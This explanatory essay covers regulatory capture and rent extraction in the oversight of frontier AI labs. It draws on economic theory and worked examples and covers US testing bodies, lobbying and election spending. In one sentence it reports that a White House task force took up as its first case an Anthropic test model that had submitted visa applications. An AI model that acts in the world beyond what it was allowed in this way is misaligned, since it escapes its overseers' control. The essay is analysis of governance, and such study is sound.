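# Regulatory capture and political leverage in the oversight of frontier AI models

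## What is regulatory capture, and who oversees frontier AI?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting. Critics now apply it to the companies that build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given time. These companies, usually called labs, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

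Governments test frontier models for danger, but they also buy the models, promote them abroad and draw on the labs' technical knowledge. The labs want favourable rules, official reassurance and freedom to release their models. So a lab can shape the body that checks it, and an official can use power over a lab to get something unrelated to safety.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out a theory of regulatory capture in 1971, in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas many economists at the time saw it as a remedy for market failure. In his account, firms compete to use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. They would rather have a barrier against new competitors than a subsidy, because newcomers would share the subsidy. Carrigan and Coglianese point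 out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never wrote the words "regulatory capture", though almost every serious discussion of capture since has cited him.

Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. He found that American states in the 1930s set stricter limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks competed hardest with trains, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later offered another explanation that fits the same data. States with longer hauls tended to have sparser populations, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads.

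Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the research since Stigler. He covers channels of influence including the revolving door (officials who leave for jobs in the industry), lobbying with information, and coercive pressure. A later article, *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, condenses his definition to firms influencing and manipulating the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. That definition is too loose to settle whether a regulator has been captured, since every firm that answers a public consultation hopes to influence the regulator.

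Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set the bar higher. On their definition, regulation must move consistently or repeatedly towards the industry's interests and away from the public's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore owes three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
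- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry sought the shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof of capture.

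They admit that the intent requirement will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, would accept weaker evidence. On a panel that The Regulatory Review covered, he argued that an agency which frequently adopts rules its industry favours "raises at least an inference of capture". That pattern seems a good reason to investigate, but like Stigler's truck data, it doesn't prove capture, because an industry can favour a rule that is also good.

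The first of the three conditions is unusually hard to meet for AI in the United States. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes that legislators have passed. The European Union's AI Act states aims against which one can judge its enforcers, but the United States has no equivalent federal statute for frontier models. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still calling for one at the end of July in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. Anyone who accuses a federal AI body of capture must therefore first argue for a standard of the public interest, which the accused can dispute.

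### Lobbying, corruption and expertise

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and it can succeed without producing capture. A lab that argues openly against a bill and wins has captured nobody if the bill was bad, or if legislators agreed with the lab only once. A government's declared preference for light rules is not capture either. On 29 September 2026, AI company leaders signed the September accord, a voluntary commitment to police themselves, at the White House. At the unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). That policy may be a mistake, but voters can see it, and we cannot tell from the speech alone whether the labs brought it about.

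Corruption involves an improper private benefit to an official, such as a bribe, and can be limited to a single decision. Capture requires repeated decisions that favor the industry, and it may involve no crime. For example, an official who hopes for an industry job may break no law by always giving the industry the benefit of the doubt.

Honest reliance on industry expertise is the hardest of the three to tell from capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites the view that existing agencies lack the legal authority, knowledge and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, and so must turn to the industry's own experts. Reiss (2014), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, objects to the presumption that close ties between regulator and industry are bad, and argues that the "capture" label hinders clear thinking about policy. Her objection is reasonable for frontier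 AI, because nobody outside a lab knows an unreleased model as well as the people who trained it. Reliance on the lab is healthy if the regulator can check what the lab tells it, for example by testing the model and publishing any disagreement. If the regulator can't run those tests, it cannot know whether its trust is deserved.

Some recent work on AI uses the term "capture" much more broadly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms under five headings, then annotated 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and what they call elusion of law, which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. This is a useful map of tactics, but it does not measure how often regulators gave way, and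 the researchers do not claim that it does. When a company breaks a privacy law and pays the fine, for instance, the regulator has enforced the law.

### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency. As an invented example, suppose a testing regime free of industry influence would be worth 100 to the public, and no regime would be worth 0. The regime is weakly captured if the labs' influence reduces its value to 60, and strongly captured if it reduces its value to minus 10. An agency that acts purely to please its industry is still only weakly captured if the public gains on balance, because the distinction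 doesn't depend on motive.

In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture, and that they "suspect" strong capture is far less common. Their caution is justified because the book rests on case studies, mostly American, and nobody has systematically counted how often each kind occurs.

Voluntary testing of AI models costs the public little, but it could still do more harm than no testing if it reassured people without finding much and so delayed a law that would have protected them. Olney's letter suggests how this could happen, since he valued the railroad commission partly as a barrier against "hasty and crude legislation".

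Capture can also increase or reduce regulation. Stigler described firms that wanted rules to shut out rivals. Other firms weaken the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. Dickinson worries mainly about the first kind. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he recommends writing fewer laws aimed at particular technologies. Birhane and colleagues worry mainly about firms weakening and evading rules, and want governments to resist. So people who diagnose capture can recommend nearly opposite remedies. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars since Stigler have moved too quickly from diagnosing capture to recommending deregulation, which makes little sense as a remedy when the industry wanted weaker rules.

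### When officials use the power for themselves

The opposite problem arises when officials use regulatory power to control a firm for their own ends. Economists have studied one form of this, rent extraction, in which officials obtain payments or favours from a firm by threatening it with costly government action. Carrigan and Coglianese count Fred McChesney's 1987 article on the subject among the extensions of Stigler's theory. The favour might be a contract on better terms or public praise. Officials turn an oversight power into a bargaining tool when they use it to obtain something that the stated risk does not justify.

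This is easier when officials have discretion, meaning that they can decide without fixed criteria, published reasons or review. Beier and MacCarthy see such discretion in the June suspension, the 18 days from 12 June 2026 when US export controls applied to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They call the power an opaque "kill switch" and predict that an administration that keeps it will ignore any new AI statute whenever that suits its short-term aims. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses that Google is among its donors.) Opacity makes it hard to rule out that officials had an improper purpose in June, but it does not show that they had one.

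Accusations against governments should meet the same standard of proof as accusations against labs. An accuser should be able to say what measures the risk justified, identify a demand that went beyond them, and produce some evidence that officials tied the lab's treatment to that demand.

Dickinson treats capture and biased enforcement as separate hazards, but both can easily occur in a single relationship because both depend on official discretion. An official who can quietly waive a test for a friendly lab can also use that test to threaten an unfriendly one. Officials and labs can also trade favors. For example, a lab might give way on a contract and get an easier examination of its next model in return. This makes single events difficult to interpret. A lenient decision may be a sign of capture, part of a bargain, or simply correct. Harsh treatment of one lab may result from a rival's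 successful lobbying.

### What oversight consists of

Oversight means that someone outside the lab tests a model, requires reports, carries out inspections or has the power to restrict the model. In pre-release testing, the lab gives a government body or an outside evaluator access to a model before the public can use it, and the testers set it tasks in fields where it could do serious harm. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some of its specialists measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and what it can do in chemistry and biology, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Others attack the model's own defences, for instance by trying to hijack an AI agent in the middle of a task. The testers provide information, but someone else has to act on it.

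Disclosure puts part of the burden of oversight on the lab, which publishes its safety plans and test results or files them with an official. Outsiders can then hold the lab to its statements, but only to the extent that someone can inspect the evidence behind them.

Incident reporting covers what goes wrong during training, testing or use. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, took up as its first case an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official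 meeting. This warning may well produce prompt reports, but it also leaves officials free to decide afterwards what counted as late.

The last power is to delay a model by requiring approval before release, or to withdraw it by ordering it off the market later. Delay hurts a lab because its rivals keep selling in the meantime. Withdrawal also hurts customers who have built the model into their work, so officials may hesitate longer to order it. Either power gives officials far more leverage than a test report does.

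### The main overseers in December 2026

In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. CAISI is a research unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and labs work with it voluntarily. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework. ExecutiveGov reported that the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. NIST now calls the body CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI", in line with an order on executive-branch vocabulary described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence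 Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

CAISI tests AI models, serves as industry's main point of contact in the government, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its job of examining the labs' products conflicts with its job of defending their interests abroad, which is a reason to watch it closely. Calling this conflict capture would require evidence that the labs worked to bring it about.

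President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk. Its 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI ends in mid-February 2027.

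| Overseer | Legal basis | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Decision of the Commerce Secretary, 2025; voluntary agreements with labs | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Presidential announcement and charter, October 2026 | No such power announced |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | No statute of its own; part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No |
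| EU AI Office | EU AI Act, 2024; part of the European Commission | No approval needed before release, but the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a lab that refuses |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025 | No; the state can seek fines |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in 2025, effective 1 January 2027 | No; the state can seek fines |

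The table omits export controls, the power that the US government used in June 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls for commercial technology. Like CAISI, it is part of the Commerce Department, so the Commerce Secretary oversees both a testing body that depends on the labs' goodwill and an office that can cut off their sales.

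## Why do governments and AI labs try to influence each other?

Labs and governments try to influence each other because each controls things the other can't easily get elsewhere. Economists developed most of the theory of such relationships between 1971 and 1991, usually with railways, airlines or utilities in mind. Some asked why an industry would want regulation and what it would pay for it, while others asked why an industry might pay to be left alone.

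### Regulation as something an industry buys

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler listed four things that an industry may seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and legal price-fixing. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

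In return, the industry must give a political party what it needs, which Stigler called "votes and resources". Voters greatly outnumber the industry, but they rarely block these deals, because learning about a policy takes effort and most policies cost each voter little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the oil industry just as well. The quotas cost each person about $25 a year, too little for almost anyone to study import policy.

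Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than they would have in an unregulated market, so the largest firms don't always win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. He also expected organised customers to resist. Vets, whose main customers were livestock farmers, obtained licensing laws later in states with more livestock. The big companies that buy from frontier labs might likewise resist a rule that raised their bills. This is a conjecture, though, and Stigler called his statistics on licensing "not robust". More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

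In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago school economist, modelled a politician who wants as much support as possible. Letting an industry charge more wins support from producers and loses it among consumers, so the politician allows the price to rise until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. That point normally lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so neither side gets everything it wants. If an AI accident made voters angry, leniency towards labs would lose officials more votes, and we should expect stricter rules even if the labs lobbied as hard as before.

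### How an agency can help a firm by finding nothing

In Peltzman's model, the politician knows everything relevant about the industry. Laffont and Tirole instead modeled a firm that knows more than its regulators in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988).

The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm makes q units of its product at a cost of C = (β − e)q, where β reflects its technology and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. Only the firm knows for certain whether its technology is good (low β) or bad (high β). Congress sees the final cost but cannot tell how much of it is due to technology and how much to effort. A firm with good technology can therefore put in less effort, pass itself off as a firm with bad technology, and keep the gain, which economists call an informational rent.

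The agency has the time and expertise to investigate. With some probability it finds proof of the firm's true technology, and otherwise it learns nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it. Congress can't tell whether an agency that reports nothing found nothing or is hiding proof, so the agency's silence is worth money to the firm.

Suppose that a firm would keep an extra $10 million if the agency said nothing, and that giving officials a benefit worth $1 to them costs the firm $4, because it has to use roundabout methods and avoid breaking the law. (Both numbers are invented.) The firm can then offer officials a benefit worth at most $2.5 million. Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for disclosure, or it can change the firm's contract so that less than $10 million depends on what the agency reports. Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of collusion leads Congress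 to reduce the amount that depends on the agency's report. The firm then has less reason to cut costs, because it keeps less of what it saves.

Officials usually benefit from industry in ways other than bribes. Laffont and Tirole list hopes of a job in the industry, friendships, campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and the industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

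Laffont and Tirole's analysis can be applied to frontier AI by replacing the firm's technology with the danger posed by a lab's model, and the agency with a government tester such as CAISI. A tester that wants to please a lab can report that it found no serious problem, or choose not to look very hard, without falsifying anything. This fits another of their results, that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress uninformed than when it gains from disclosure.

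The analogy has limits. In the model, everyone knows how likely the agency is to discover the truth, but nobody knows this very precisely for tests of frontier models, which makes an empty report even harder to interpret. The model also has a Congress that cares only about society's welfare, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. This leaves out the possibility that the people receiving the report want something from the lab themselves.

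### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalled joining a White House economic council in 1976 and hoping to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised that many of them already knew quite a bit, and even more surprised that some industries were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

Yandle's explanation, published in 1983, uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them too, because illegal liquor sells better when the legal shops are shut. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle had come to think that regulators minimised their own burdens, such as the risk of making a mistake, the work of enforcement, and trouble with legislators. He had previously assumed that they were trying, and failing, to minimise costs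 to society. On trouble with legislators, he cited research by Faith, Leavens and Tollison, who found that the Federal Trade Commission was less likely to act against firms based in the districts of congressmen on its oversight committees.

The bootleggers and the Baptists don't have to meet, or even like each other, to support the same law. We also can't judge whether the Baptists are right from the bootleggers' profit, since closing bars on Sunday might reduce drunkenness whoever makes money from it. In AI, people who sincerely fear a catastrophe could support the same bill as a lab that expects it to hurt smaller rivals. (A later section covers whether labs have behaved this way.) To evaluate the bill, one would have to look at what it does, because its supporters' motives are not much help.

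### Paying to be left alone

McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, argued that much of what looks like buying favours is rent extraction. Suppose Congress considers a tax of $1 on every six-pack of beer. Brewers have already paid for their plants and equipment, and the tax would reduce their return, so they would pay politicians up to the amount they stood to lose to stop it. Politicians may prefer this to the tax, since tax revenue goes to the Treasury and contributions go to their campaigns. McChesney reports that legislators' slang for such bills includes "milker bills" and "juice bills".

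McChesney suggests that a firm might offer a politician something other than money, such as endorsing them, keeping a plant open in the right district, or staying silent about a bill it would normally oppose. A search of AI labs' campaign donations would miss all three.

An organised group with money is a much easier target than the general public. McChesney imagines a tax of $1 on each of 285 million Americans. They would collectively pay a lot to avoid it, but nobody could collect 25 cents from each of them. Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, a review of McChesney's book on the subject, adds that success in an innovative industry may be a good predictor of who gets targeted, and gives Microsoft as an example. Frontier labs fit this description well. There are only a few of them, the leaders have large revenues, and each spends heavily on training a model before it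 can sell access to it.

The evidence for rent extraction is suggestive at best. McChesney studied the share prices of drug companies after President Clinton threatened to control prices in health care. As Sidak recounts, the companies lost value during the threat and didn't recover it when the Democrats dropped the plan in September 1994, or when Republicans won Congress that November. McChesney concluded that the companies had paid to have the threat withdrawn. But investors might also have expected the threat to return, or become more pessimistic about drug prices for some unrelated reason.

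I think the larger difficulty is distinguishing rent extraction from capture, which requires knowing whether the threatened rule was justified as well as who paid whom. McChesney tends to assume that the threatened measure is harmful, in which case paying politicians to drop it makes society better off. But if the measure is a safety rule that would have prevented a disaster, the same payment buys a harmful exemption.

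### What each side wants in frontier AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed an explicit exchange between governments and AI labs. A lab could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the lab's models could not sue the lab in tort, the branch of law that covers compensation for injuries. Most exchanges between governments and labs are less explicit and cover more than this one.

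Labs want from governments:

- protection from lawsuits, and rules that stay the same long enough to plan around;
- permission to release models without delay;
- contracts, and help against burdensome rules abroad;
- official reassurance that makes customers less nervous;
- in some cases, rules that cost their rivals more than themselves.

Officials want from labs:

- an early look at capabilities that many other people, some of them hostile, will soon have;
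- access to models for security tests before release;
- technical advice, and data on how people use AI at work;
- models for their own agencies and armed forces, on good terms;
- public support, or at least an absence of public criticism.

Several of these are normal parts of good oversight. Ball's list of useful safeguards includes both security testing before release and data on economic use. Others, like cheap contracts and public praise, have nothing to do with whether a model is safe. The problem is that governments and labs can discuss all of them in the same conversation.

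Ball also points out that frontier labs are relatively easy to oversee without a much bigger government because there are so few of them. Their small number makes them easier to threaten, too. But it also leaves a government with fewer alternative suppliers if it has a dispute with one lab, so the labs have some leverage as well.

### A worked example: who can afford the rules?

Suppose, with illustrative figures, a new law requires every AI developer to run tests, keep records and employ compliance staff, and this costs $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that earns $40 billion a year and 20% for a firm that earns $100 million.

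A $50,000 cost would be the same relative burden for the small firm as the $20 million is for the large lab. The large lab would rather not spend the money, but it may still gain from the law if the small firm has to raise its prices, cancel a product or close.

Regulation has had similar effects in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view that even rules with good effects overall can reduce competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, meant to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the industry.

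If the law exempts developers that earn less than $500 million, the small firm pays nothing while the large lab still pays its $20 million, so the law now slightly favours the small firm instead of the large lab. A large lab that supports the law with this exemption can hardly be trying to crush small rivals through compliance costs, though it may have other selfish reasons. If the same lab lobbies to remove the exemption, its motives deserve much more scrutiny.

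An exemption also creates problems. A firm whose revenue grows just past $500 million suddenly faces a bill worth 4% of that revenue, while a new lab with rich investors and no sales could train a dangerous model and remain exempt. Legislators can avoid this by basing the threshold on the model, for instance on the computing used to train it, instead of on the company's revenue. But Ball warns that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the leaders today will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the companies at the frontier, covering all their models and internal practices.

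### A worked example: what is a delay worth?

The second example, also illustrative, concerns threats. Suppose that officials can delay the release of a model by D days, that each day costs the lab L, and that a court will stop the delay before it begins with probability p. The lab's expected loss is then

(1 − p) × D × L.

If D is 30, L is $20 million and p is 0.2, the threat is worth 0.8 × 30 × $20 million, or $480 million. A lab that cares only about its expected costs would accept any condition that costs it less than this. The condition might be a $50 million programme of extra biosecurity testing. It might equally be a $50 million discount on a government contract. The lab's calculation is identical in both cases, and nothing in the formula measures how dangerous the model is. **So a lab's agreement to a condition is not evidence that the condition was justified.**

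Here is the value of the threat for other delays and other courts, with L still at $20 million a day:

| Chance that a court stops the delay | 10-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | $600 million | $1,800 million |
| 0.2 | $160 million | $480 million | $1,440 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $300 million | $900 million |
| 0.9 | $20 million | $60 million | $180 million |

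Deadlines and courts can both reduce the threat. A 10-day limit cuts it by two-thirds compared with a 30-day delay, whatever the court does, and a court that is 90% likely to intervene cuts it by 90%.

However, the formula overstates how much courts protect the lab, because it assumes that they rule immediately. If a judge takes 20 days to decide whether to stop a 30-day delay, a lab with a 90% chance of winning still loses 20 days for certain and another day on average, which costs it $420 million instead of $60 million. A deadline, meanwhile, achieves nothing if officials can renew the delay when it expires.

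The idea of discounting a threat by its chance of surviving in court comes from Sidak, who used it against McChesney. He asked why a firm shouldn't "just say no" and sue. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's rules, made after a 1996 law, on what established local telephone companies could charge rivals for using parts of their networks. The companies persuaded an appeals court to suspend the pricing rules and then to throw them out, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the commission did have authority over such pricing. Sidak acknowledges that litigation costs money. For a lab facing a $480 million loss, legal fees would probably matter less than the prospect of suing an important customer.

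The model leaves out a good deal:

- The $480 million is a ceiling on what the lab would pay, and the actual price depends on bargaining. Officials may ask for much less. Sidak suggests that extraction works best when few people notice it.
- Carrying out the threat can hurt the officials, who may need the model themselves or face angry customers. A lab that knows this may call their bluff.
- The two sides will meet again. A lab that gives in cheaply this time may invite another demand, and one that resists may suffer for it later.
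- L is not really constant. A week's delay may cost little, whereas a longer one might let a rival win customers who never come back.
- Some delays are worth having. If the model has a dangerous flaw, 30 days to fix it could save the public far more than $600 million, and might even save the lab money.

The last omission matters most for policy. A government that could never delay a model would have no leverage to misuse, but it also couldn't hold back a dangerous model. A later section considers designs that might preserve this power while limiting its misuse.

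### Three tests for a bargaining tool

Since the lab's consent tells us so little, we need some other way to judge whether officials are using an oversight power as a bargaining tool. The theories above suggest three questions:

- Would any lab in the same position face the same demand?
- Does the demand address the stated risk?
- Are the reasons public and open to review?

Whether officials treat similar labs equally can help show their motives. In theory, officials who want to extract something will choose a lab that has a lot to lose or has annoyed them, while officials worried about a danger will make the same demand wherever they find it. Dickinson makes a related point in his defence of general laws, which apply to everyone, "politically favored or not". The comparison is between labs whose models have similar capabilities and safeguards, so an official can properly treat one lab more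 strictly if its model is more dangerous. Equal treatment doesn't prove that officials aren't trying to extract something, because a milker bill (one proposed to draw political contributions from those it threatens) can target a whole industry.

The test closest to the definition of a bargaining tool is whether the demand addresses the stated risk. Suppose officials hold back a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Requiring better safeguards against biological misuse would reduce that risk, but a discount on a defence contract would not, even if officials demanded one from every lab. A demand for "more information" is harder to judge, because information could be relevant to almost any danger and officials could ask for far more of it than the danger warrants. If officials would keep insisting on their original condition even after the lab removed the danger in some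 other way, they probably want it for its own sake.

Public reasons and review partly address the problem that Laffont and Tirole described, in which an agency can hide what it knows. Outsiders can't apply the other two tests without knowing what officials demanded and why. Review also raises p, the chance that someone will stop an unjustified delay. In a companion paper on regulatory hearings, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), Laffont and Tirole consider a regulator who may side with the industry, and note that a hearing lets watchdog groups try to change the proposed rule.

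Officials sometimes have good reason to keep evidence secret. They shouldn't publish instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, for example, though they could still show the evidence to a judge in private and publish a summary. Secrecy is therefore a weaker sign of an improper purpose than a demand that is irrelevant to the risk. This matters for the June suspension, which a later section examines.

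The same questions apply to favours. If officials waive a test for one lab, we can ask whether a rival with a similar model would get the same waiver, whether anything about the model makes the test unnecessary, and whether the officials have explained their decision. If the answer to all three is no, that is reason to suspect capture, though not enough to prove it.

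## How do AI labs influence the rules made for them?

AI labs lobby, hire former officials, pay for research and supply much of what governments know about the technology. Some labs and their executives also fund election campaigns. These activities are fairly easy to document. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show that such efforts moved a rule away from the public interest, which is much harder.

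### What people in AI policy report

The main early evidence comes from 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, a foundation's grantmakers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

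| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

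Agenda-setting by AI labs often meant warning that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. As an example of withholding information, one expert mentioned how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than the people questioning them.

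Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, but most worried that capture could lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

Wei and colleagues also asked the experts they interviewed what AI regulation should achieve, and the answers included 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The experts therefore had no shared account of the public interest beyond avoiding harm.

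The sample was small and not random, and the experts chose from a list they were given. The counts reflect which channels the experts considered important, which may differ from the channels that work. The counts are also nearly three years old. One expert thought, correctly, that donations were not yet a dominant channel but soon would be.

### Counting tactics in the news

Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but the total depends heavily on which articles they chose. They took 25 from a collection researchers had compiled of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%.

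The total also depends on who labels the articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. For example, one researcher had labelled a partnership between the French lab Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team removed that label after deciding that only an explicit threat should count.

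Discussion like this is a normal way to handle material that needs interpretation, but another team could easily have reached a different total. Some of the tactics counted, such as lobbying, are legal and often harmless.

### What officials hear

US agencies usually have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can assess. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

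Evidence from public comments, at least, gives little support to the idea. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them. Commenters who relied heavily on their own work came from every sector except government and individuals. Of all self-citations, 55% came from 38 organisations, only 10 of which were businesses.

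Counting citations is an indirect way to look for influence, though, because a lab can describe unpublished test results without citing anything, or present them in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues also couldn't check whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals had not yet led to one. The earlier research they review is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

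Congress chooses the witnesses for its hearings, and it has favoured people from the technology industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the industry. But affiliation is only a rough guide to what a witness will say. The last of the six hearings featured critics who had worked at or helped govern the companies, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns.

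### Lobbying and election money

According to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their federal lobbying sharply since 2023. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic disclosed $280,000 and $720,000 in the same years. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $24 million in 2024. These figures exclude lobbying in the states, where most of the important American fights over frontier AI have taken place.

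Election spending now far exceeds the labs' lobbying budgets. AI super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its large donors. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

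In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the anti-regulation committees as "backed by OpenAI". The November article instead names Brockman, OpenAI's president. The difference matters for holding companies to the same standard. Anthropic backs its side as a company, while the money on the other side that we can connect to OpenAI comes from Brockman and his wife. A president's donation is evidence about a company's leadership, but it isn't the same as a decision by the company.

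The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to call a clear victory for light regulation.

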